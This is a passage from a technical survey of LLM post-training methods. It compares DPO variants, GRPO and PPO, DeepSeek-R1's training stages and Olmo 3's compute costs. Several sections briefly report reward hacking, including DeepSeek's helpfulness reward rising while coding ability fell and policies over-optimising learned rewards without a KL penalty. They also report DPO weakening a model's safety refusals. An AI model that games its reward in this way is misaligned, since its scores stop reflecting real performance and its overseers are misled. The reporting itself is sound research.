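| KTO | 50.48% | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.621 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | – | – |
| BetaDPO | 45.75% | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.115 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68% | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | −11.54 | < 0.0001 |

Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. But with 19 comparisons, chance would probably produce at least one such result. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05/19 = 0.0026. ORPO's gain does not meet this threshold. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO, and it performs worse.

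This does not prove that the variants are equally good. DPO's accuracy varied so much between runs that a variant would have needed to beat it by about six points to pass the corrected test. Taken alone, ORPO's result is consistent with a true gain of 1 to 7 points. Li states that five seeds were enough to detect a one-point difference, but one point is roughly the standard error of the comparison between DPO and ORPO.

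ORPO may also have come first because its loss is mostly SFT. At this model size, plain SFT on the correct solutions scored 54.4%, higher than any of the 20 methods. DPOP, which came second, also has a term that keeps the probability of the chosen answer from falling. Meng and colleagues' results for the Mistral base model fit this explanation. After preference training on general chat data, ORPO scored 42% on GSM8K, compared with 22% for both DPO and SimPO.

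### One, ten and fifty points

Li compared eight methods on Qwen models of 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters to estimate how much each choice matters. The last column of the table gives a difference of about the same size from the study.

| Choice | Li's estimate | A difference of that size on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 50 points | DPO: 34.0% at 0.5 billion parameters, 83.9% at 7 billion |
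| Training paradigm | 10 points | At 7 billion: SFT 76.4%, SimPO 85.8% |
| Online or offline | 9 points | At 1.5 billion: a form of GRPO 58.0%, DPO 49.1% |
| Loss function | 1 point | At 1.5 billion: DPO, IPO and KTO within 1.2 points |

The 50-point figure for model size mostly reflects what the models could do before Li trained them. At that stage the smallest model scored 19.6% and the largest 75.8%, a gap of 56 points. The 50 points therefore don't measure an effect of post-training, though starting from the strongest model one can afford is still good advice.

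The figure for the loss is too low even by Li's own results. Li found that a bug had given every run the same data order, regardless of seed. In new runs without the bug, DPO, IPO and KTO were 3.2 points apart, and SimPO was 10 points below DPO. The new runs did not repeat the comparison of 20 variants. In that comparison, 12 variants ended with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, although their accuracies differed, so it is unclear what the standard deviations in the table measure.

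### Rankings that reverse with model size

The order of the methods also changed from one model size to another. The table uses the corrected runs where Li had them.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
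| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

SimPO ranked last of the five methods up to 3 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, while SFT went from best at 1.5 billion to worst at 7 billion. Only the largest model was trained with LoRA, but this probably didn't cause the changes in ranking, because training the 3-billion-parameter model with and without LoRA gave similar results.

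The marking rule probably explains much of the reversal. These scores count an answer only if it appears in the required format. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% under this rule but 62.9% when answers in other formats also counted. At 7 billion parameters, the more flexible rule gives 85.0% for DPO, 83.1% for IPO, 82.5% for KTO, 81.0% for SimPO and 80.3% for SFT. SimPO drops from first to fourth, and the range across the five methods shrinks from 9.4 points to 4.7. Li also attributes the reversal to format but still recommends SimPO for models of 7 billion parameters or more, which the flexible scores don't support.

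### SimPO's settings and the choice of task

Li did not tune the variants individually and describes their settings as published defaults. But for SimPO, Li lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) used β = 2.0 and γ = 1.0.

The difference is large because SimPO's β multiplies an average per token, while DPO's multiplies a total over the whole answer. With Li's values, the chosen answer meets the margin only when its average log-probability leads by γ/β = 5, which makes its tokens on average about 150 times as likely as those of the rejected answer. With β = 2 and γ = 1, a factor of 1.6 is enough. SimPO's last place is therefore weak evidence against the method. Li's values can't fully explain the result, though, since Li lists the same ones for the 7-billion-parameter model,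 where SimPO did well.

The conclusion also depends on the task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the methods Li compared differed by only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and by 0.47 points on three tests of general reasoning. Li reads this as evidence that the algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. But each run lasted only about 150 updates, which may have changed little besides how the models answer GSM8K problems. Li did not test chat or code, although many of the variants came from work on chat, where problems such as length bias are common.

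### A comparison with tuned settings

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) covered some of what Li left out. It tested eight losses on chat, with at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On Arena-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 2.6% after SFT. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO raised this to between 19.0% and 21.5%, with a margin of error of about two points. With proper tuning, SimPO was level with the others, and adding a preference stage mattered far more than the choice among these four losses.

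The other four losses did worse, at 13.5% to 17.3%. They raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately, while DPO and its close relatives depend only on the difference between the two scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that these four losses waste training on pairs the model already ranks correctly. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B but was unclear with a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

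They also tested ORPO with and without a separate SFT stage. Trained directly from the base model, ORPO scored 14.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. When the team ran SFT first and then used only ORPO's preference term, it scored 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. There is also little need to remove the SFT stage, because with only 10% of the SFT data, or about 21,000 dialogues, every method reached at least 95% of the score it reached with all of it.

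### What the reference model was doing

Zhao disagrees that the reference model is optional, although these results could suggest it is. Zhao writes that the differences between variants "are not cosmetic" because removing the reference changes the implicit regularisation.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, make this precise. They show that, apart from its length normalisation and margin, SimPO follows from an objective that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, meaning for spreading probability over many answers. With the KL penalty, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(r(x, y)/β). With the entropy bonus, whose strength is α, the reference model drops out:

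π*(y|x) proportional to exp(r(x, y)/α)

Suppose the reference model gives a sensible answer 99.9% of the time and gibberish 0.1% of the time, and a faulty reward model scores both equally. The KL penalty keeps the ratio at 999 to 1, but the entropy bonus makes the two equally likely because its formula doesn't include the reference model's probabilities.

SimPO trains on fixed pairs of mostly sensible answers, and in practice it doesn't yield a model that answers with gibberish half the time. Meng and colleagues measured only a modest KL divergence from the starting model, which they attribute to a low learning rate and varied data. They warn that the method could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates.

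The reference model may add little when a team trains on fixed pairs, but there is a stronger reason to keep it in online training, where the model generates its own training answers. Çağatan and Akgün used online reinforcement learning to train Pythia models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which normally works well with a KL penalty, all three models over-optimised the reward when an entropy bonus replaced the penalty. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still failed to beat SFT. Removing the bonus altogether made no difference for the smallest model, so its stability came from the low learning rate. Each setting had only one run.

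### Preference training on a new domain

Benchmark questions often resemble the training data, but users' requests may not. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how well preference training carries over to a new domain. In one test, they had human preferences for summaries of Reddit posts but wanted a model that summarises news. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-5-nano.

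| Training | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT and DPO on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT and GRPO on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| SFT on synthetic news data | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| SFT and DPO on synthetic news data | 95.8% | 78.5% |
| SFT and KTO on synthetic news data | 95.4% | 83.0% |
| SFT and ORPO on synthetic news data | 96.8% | 82.4% |

DPO's win rate fell by 32 points between Reddit and news, while GRPO's fell by less than 4. Karouzos and colleagues see this as a sign that online training specialises less, but the two methods did about equally well on news. GRPO's win rate fell less because training had raised it so little on Reddit.

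Changing the data helped much more. A larger model wrote a new summary of each news article, and the team marked it as chosen and the dataset's own summary as rejected. Training on these pairs raised DPO's win rate on news by 20 points, but no preference method beat plain SFT on the new summaries. A tenth of the synthetic data worked about as well as all of it, so a team with access to a stronger model would need to generate relatively few summaries.

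But the models trained this way lost variety. On a measure of how much meaning varies between summaries of the same text, SFT on Reddit scored 0.46 and DPO on Reddit 0.24, while DPO, KTO and ORPO on synthetic data scored 0.07 to 0.08. About 10% of the summaries followed one of the larger model's templates, with openings such as "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human-written summaries. The judge did not penalise this because each summary read well on its own.

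In the same study, the choice of loss greatly affected the safety of OLMo 3 7B. After SFT on synthetic data, the model gave safe answers to 95.6% of prompts about violence. Further training with DPO on synthetic pairs cut this to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. The result resembles Razin and colleagues' experiment, in which DPO weakened the refusals it was meant to strengthen. Llama 3.1 8B stayed above 95% with all three losses, so a loss that is safe on one model may not be safe on another.

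## DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning without a critic

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipped update but has no critic. For most of the training, a program that checked final answers replaced the reward model. Most open projects have since dropped the critic too.

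### One round of GRPO

DeepSeek's researchers had introduced GRPO a year earlier, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), to train a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. They objected that PPO's critic is usually about as large as the policy and must predict the final reward at every token, even though the reward model scores only the finished answer.

GRPO works out how good an answer is by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt. One round has four steps:

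1. The policy generates a group of answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model or a checking program scores every answer.
3. The training software subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of every token in that answer.
4. The software applies PPO's clipped update with these advantages.

For answer i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

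Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the policy tries a mathematics problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the standard deviation for rewards of 0 and 1 as √(mean × (1 − mean)), which is 0.433 here. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

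Every token in the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73, even if the answer began with a mistake that the model later corrected. With a good critic, the mistaken part could get a lower advantage. To discourage such mistakes, GRPO relies on them appearing more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Hard problems therefore need large groups. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of four contains both right and wrong answers 34% of the time, and a group of 16 does 81% of the time.

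GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward, where PPO subtracts it at each token, to the loss. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues point out that PPO's penalty accumulates over the tokens, which may discourage long answers, a drawback for a model meant to reason at length.

A simpler related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example, the correct answer gets 1 − 0 = 1 and each wrong one gets 0 − 1/3 = −0.33. *Back to Basics* (2024) applied RLOO to human feedback and credits the estimator to a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues. Lambert explains that leaving an answer's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. He adds that in practice RLOO and GRPO differ mainly in clipping and in where they apply the KL penalty.

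### Memory and extra answers

Removing the critic saves 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model, at 16 bytes per parameter. Each frozen model that a team can also remove saves another 14 GB.

| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Total before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with reward and reference models | 2 | 2 | 252 GB |
| PPO with a checking program and no KL penalty | 2 | 0 | 224 GB |
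| GRPO with reward and reference models | 1 | 2 | 140 GB |
| GRPO with a checking program and a reference model | 1 | 1 | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a checking program and no KL penalty | 1 | 0 | 112 GB |

Apart from generation, the last version needs no more memory than SFT, but it requires more answers per prompt. PPO can learn from a single answer, while DeepSeek generated 64 per question for its mathematics model and 16 for R1. At the generation speed measured for OpenRLHF, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 1.1 GPU-hours to answer 1,000 prompts once and about 18 GPU-hours to answer them 16 times.

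The additional answers improve the estimate of the average reward and also serve as training data. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) tests these two uses separately, with 128 problems per batch. Training on 256 answers per problem worked better than training on 64, but generating 256 and using most of them only to estimate the average reward worked no better than generating 64. Almost all the benefit came from training the policy on a wider range of solutions rather than from a more accurate average.

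### Rewards from a checking program

GRPO doesn't require verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's mathematics model was trained with a learned reward model, but Guo and colleagues used fixed rules for R1's reasoning tasks. A mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and code had to pass a set of tests. The model earned a second reward for marking off its reasoning from its final answer. The team avoided learned reward models for these tasks because policies had found ways to exploit them in long training runs, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute.

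A checking program removes the cost of labelling preference pairs and collecting new labels as the policy changes, but somebody still has to supply the problems. R1's training set had 26,000 problems in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 on fixing bugs, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. Thousands of the contest problems had no public tests, so DeepSeek used an older model to write them. The team discarded tests that correct programs failed and, from the rest, selected those that caught faulty programs.

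The saving applies only to tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. For the moon prompt, a program can check the number of sentences but not whether a six-year-old would understand them. The team names writing as a task for which it had no reliable reward, and describes large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open problem.

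### The stages of R1

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base without any SFT. The base model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Over 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions.

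R1 went through four stages to correct this:

1. SFT on thousands of worked solutions. Most began as correct answers from R1-Zero, which people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote in a readable style.
2. GRPO on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
3. A second round of SFT, starting again from the base model, on about 800,000 examples. Around 600,000 were reasoning answers from the stage 2 model that had passed a correctness check. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
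4. GRPO for 1,700 steps on a mixture of tasks. In the last 400 steps, the team added general prompts, scored by reward models.

The team trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs labelled by DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers. They trained a separate safety model on 106,000 answers marked safe or unsafe.

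The table shows scores after each stage. AlpacaEval 2 is the length-controlled version.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 24.7% | 53.6% |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 50.1% | 77.0% |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 55.8% | 73.2% |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8% | 87.6% | 92.3% |

Verifiable rewards produced nearly all of the mathematical ability before the last stage. That stage added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 16.7 on Arena-Hard, so the rewards learned from preferences probably mattered a great deal for chat. Part of the gain may be specific to the benchmarks, because DeepSeek-V3 labelled the preference pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format for judges.

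DeepSeek applied the preference rewards only briefly, at the end of training, because longer training against them led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. This is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured.

### The compute bill

Guo and colleagues report the cost of R1 in hours on Nvidia's H800, priced at $2 per hour.

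| Work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Nearly all of the 147,000 GPU-hours went to reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training the underlying model took 2.788 million GPU-hours and cost about $5.6 million, with only 5,000 of those hours spent on post-training. R1's post-training therefore used almost 30 times as much compute as that model's post-training a month or so earlier.

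More than two-thirds of the cost was for R1-Zero, which served mainly as an experiment and a source of examples for R1. The total excludes staff costs, the human work of rewriting and checking examples, and preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older GPUs.

Other teams have spent both more and far less. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 258,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $530,000, for the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1, a model with 456 billion parameters. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Those 216 GPU-hours would cost about $860 at $4 per GPU-hour. The trained model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.7% for the base model with the same prompt format.

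That low price depended on the base model, Qwen. Liu and colleagues suspect that its developers included question-and-answer text in pretraining, because it answered questions readily without any SFT. Reinforcement learning with a checking program needs some correct answers to reward, so a team with a weaker base model would probably pay more.

### Corrections to GRPO

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign of better reasoning. Liu and colleagues showed that part of the growth can come from the GRPO formula. The original loss averages over the tokens of each answer, so long wrong answers are penalised less per token than short ones. With an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is 0.00058 for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and a quarter of that for one of 4,000. Liu and colleagues found the same averaging in several popular PPO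 implementations.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a second bias, because it gives more weight to problems that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. If seven of eight answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split. The total size of the advantages in the lopsided group is then 66% of that in the evenly split group, whereas without the division it would be 44%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, exaggerates this effect when it describes the formula as shouting about lopsided prompts and almost whispering about contested ones.

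Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. In their tests, it stopped wrong answers from growing longer and kept accuracy about the same, so the main benefit was generating fewer tokens.

DAPO, another 2025 revision, makes several changes, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) sets out:

- It averages the loss over all the tokens in a group, so long answers no longer get a smaller penalty per token.
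- It discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. This keeps every batch useful, but the team has already paid to generate the discarded answers.
- It sets a higher upper limit for clipping. With the usual limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the push. A higher limit lets the policy learn unusual but useful steps faster.
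- It drops the KL penalty.

Lambert notes that many reasoning projects now drop the KL penalty entirely. *AgentMath* (2025), for example, omits it to encourage exploration. DeepSeek kept a weak penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with 0.04 for its earlier mathematics model, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty can be dropped because a program that checks final answers stays just as accurate as the policy changes. This argument doesn't apply to learned rewards, since Çağatan and Akgün's policies over-optimised them when trained without the penalty.

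### When a critic pays for itself

When DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on the MATH benchmark, PPO did considerably worse at the usual λ of 0.95 but nearly matched GRPO at λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline. Guo and colleagues preferred GRPO because it needed less memory and less tuning.

In November 2026, researchers at Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, published a much larger comparison. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, ran more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same policy loss and the same number of answers per update, which the study calls the batch size. There were three settings:

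- **Control:** small networks learned to balance a pendulum or make a simulated cheetah run, in episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions.
- **Mathematics:** the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model solved problems in a single answer of up to 4,096 tokens.
- **Terminal:** the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 completed computer tasks by typing commands, over as many as 64 turns.

The team also varied how heavily PPO relied on its critic. In the advantage of a long answer's first token, the actual result has almost no weight with heavy reliance, 14% with medium reliance and 51% with light reliance. The table shows average test scores in per cent.

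| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, medium | PPO, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

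PPO performed better than GRPO at small batch sizes. At large batch sizes, GRPO outperformed the version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic and matched the other two.

The reason is a trade-off between variance and bias. A gradient computed from a few answers is noisy because it depends on which answers the policy happened to generate. A critic removes some of this noise by predicting part of the reward, but its prediction errors consistently push the gradient in a wrong direction. A larger batch averages out the noise but does not correct the critic's errors.

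Wei and colleagues express this as the expected cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction:

expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c is the cosine that the method would reach with an unlimited batch. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With a batch of 16 answers, PPO reaches a cosine of 0.30 and GRPO 0.20. With 1,024 answers, PPO reaches 0.76 and GRPO 0.85. The two methods are equal at about 430 answers.

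Longer tasks add noise, so GRPO needs larger batches to catch up with PPO. On the pendulum task, GRPO overtook PPO with heavy reliance on the critic at a batch size of 4 when episodes had 5 actions, but only at 65,536 when they had 200. *Learning Without Critics?*, an earlier study of similar control tasks, also found that methods without a critic fell behind PPO on all but short tasks. Wei and colleagues measured noise and bias directly only in the control tasks, so the evidence that the explanation also holds for language models is the similar pattern of scores.

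On the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 took an estimated 91 H100 GPU-hours and scored slightly higher than GRPO with a batch of 512, which took 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 hours of preliminary training for the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. A team doing a single run would need those hours too, for a total of 141, still less than half of GRPO's. At a batch size of 2,048, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less compute.

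These results weaken the usual case for GRPO in small teams that have enough memory for a critic. A team with one or two GPUs may not have enough, at least without LoRA or a shared network like Hydra-RLHF's. But with a checking program and no KL penalty, PPO's 224 GB comes to 28 GB per GPU on an eight-GPU server, before activations. A team with such a server but limited compute is likely to use small batches, and the critic helped most when batches were small.

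PPO still takes more skilled work, since the critic has its own learning rate and may need its own batch size. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that larger batches steadied the policy's gradients but did little to steady the critic's. The terminal results come from one small model with one training run per setting, so the size of PPO's lead is uncertain. For short problems whose answers take little compute to generate, a team can simply use GRPO with a larger batch. The case for trying PPO is stronger for agents that take dozens of steps, because each additional answer uses many more tokens and takes time in the agent's environment.

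## Olmo 3: an itemised account of post-training

In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit behind Tülu 2.5, released Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It also published the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of GPUs and the running time for most stages, and some of the time lost to faults, whereas DeepSeek reported R1's costs only for large blocks of work. The figures are most complete for Olmo 3 Think 32B, a reasoning model like R1.

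### Three stages and their scores

The team trained the Think models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with mostly verifiable rewards.

The SFT data had about 2.25 million examples, and two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote most of the answers. The team then ran DPO on 200,000 preference pairs. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO without a KL penalty on about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked the answers to the mathematics, code and instruction-following prompts. The remaining fifth were general chat prompts, and another language model scored those answers. After the release, the team continued reinforcement learning for three weeks and published the result as Olmo 3.1.

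| Benchmark (32 billion parameters) | SFT | DPO | RL (Olmo 3) | Longer RL (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |

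DPO produced most of the gain in code, and reinforcement learning nearly doubled the score for following precise instructions. On chat, reinforcement learning reversed DPO's gain, leaving the final score the same as after SFT. In experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model, training on instruction following alone had lowered AlpacaEval scores, and mixing in chat prompts had prevented this. The same mixture did not prevent the decline at 32 billion parameters.

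Ettinger and colleagues tested whether DPO still helps when reinforcement learning follows it, using the 7-billion-parameter model with one run per combination of stages. The average score on ten benchmarks was 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 after all three. Adding DPO to SFT therefore helped slightly more than adding reinforcement learning. DPO raised the score by 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and by 2.2 points with it.

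How much a stage adds depends on what the model has already learned. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers without long reasoning, scored 8.2% on AIME 2025 after SFT, 23.3% after DPO and 57.9% after reinforcement learning. The Think model had already reached 66.2% after SFT because its training examples contained full reasoning.

### Learning from the contrast between two answers

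For the Think model's judge-free preference pairs, the team took the chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size. They call this delta learning because the training signal is the difference between the two answers. They compared it with further SFT on the chosen answers, using an early version of the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Average of ten benchmarks |
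|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, source of the chosen answers | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, source of the rejected answers | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 |
| The same model after more SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| The same model after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Training Olmo 3 to imitate answers from a model that scored 13 points higher made it worse, perhaps because its earlier SFT data was already better than those answers. However, it improved when trained to prefer the same answers over much weaker ones.

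Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had shown the effect in an extreme form in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. When both answers had three headings, the average hardly changed. The model had learned to use more headings, and it used far more than any answer in the training data. This explains how weak answers can improve a stronger model, but also how training can greatly exaggerate a small unintended difference between answers, such as length.

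Geng and colleagues then tried the method on the full post-training recipe for Tülu 3, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. The original preference data used answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters, and labelling them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. The team replaced this data with answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, marked as chosen, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, marked as rejected. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu model's average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored 57.5.

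To find out what mattered most, the researchers built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers also helped, but made little difference once they were about as good as those of the model in training.

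Even with a positive gap, pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made Tülu worse than before DPO. In each case, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely during training, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments. Geng and colleagues suspect that the damage was greater here because even the rejected answers were better than Tülu's own, so DPO was suppressing good behaviour.

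They also proved a version of the result for a simple linear classifier. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a model's parameters and the correct ones, so that a perfect model has α = 1. The student starts at α₀, and it learns to prefer the labels of a teacher at α₊ to those of a weaker teacher at α₋. Training for a suitable length of time can improve the student if

(α₊ − α₋) · (1 − α₀²) − α₀ · s > 0

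Here s measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the direction of the student's errors. Suppose the student has α₀ = 0.8, so it misclassifies 20% of cases, and the teachers have 0.5 and 0.3, so they misclassify 33% and 40%. The first term is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. If the errors are unrelated, s is close to zero in a model with many parameters, and the student improves even though both teachers are worse than it is. Language models trained on similar text may well share errors, so the proof illustrates the mechanism but doesn't guarantee it will work for them.

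For the Instruct model's data, Ettinger and colleagues first modernised their older pipeline with better models to write the answers and a better judge. This did not improve the average score, which was 55.4 compared with 55.5 for the old data, probably because nearly all the answers were now good. Including weak models for every prompt and always rejecting the worst answer raised the score to 57.4. Pairs based on model size alone gave 57.6, and combining the two kinds gave 60.4. About two-thirds of that last increase came from a single reasoning benchmark, so the benefit may be narrower than the average suggests.

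Scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, so the team had to tune the dataset size as well as the learning rate.

Delta learning removes the cost of human labelling, which would be $800,000 to $1.4 million for 200,000 labels at Meta's estimated prices. However, the pairs are based on the assumption that a larger model's answer is better, and contain no information about what people prefer. That assumption suits mathematics and code more than tone or safety, where it may not hold.

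### The bill for the 32-billion-parameter model

The project took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs, from the start of pretraining to the evaluation of Olmo 3 Think 32B. Pretraining took 47 of those days and post-training took nine. The table shows the cost at the team's figure of $2 per GPU-hour and at the $3 that Li used in the 2026 comparison of DPO variants.

| Work | GPUs and time | GPU-hours | At $2 | At $3 |
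|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, all phases | 512 for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 37.5 days | 1,038,336 | $2.08 million | $3.12 million |
| SFT at four learning rates | 4 × 256 for 36 hours | 36,864 | $74,000 | $111,000 |
| DPO, each job in the sweep | 64 for up to 18 hours | 1,152 | $2,300 | $3,500 |
| RL for Olmo 3 | 224 for about 5 days | 26,880 | $54,000 | $81,000 |
| Further RL for Olmo 3.1 | 224 for 21 days | 112,896 | $226,000 | $339,000 |

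Ettinger and colleagues don't say how many jobs the DPO sweep contained, so its total GPU-hours are uncertain. If the sweep had filled the whole cluster for 18 hours, it would have used 18,432, half as many as SFT.

Even with that generous allowance, the training runs for the original Olmo 3 add up to about 82,000 GPU-hours, whereas reserving the cluster for nine days takes 221,000. The other 139,000 presumably covered evaluation, failed and repeated jobs, and idle GPUs, which a team renting the same cluster would also have to pay for. With the extra three weeks for Olmo 3.1, post-training comes to 334,000 GPU-hours ($670,000 to $1 million), about a third of the compute used for pretraining.

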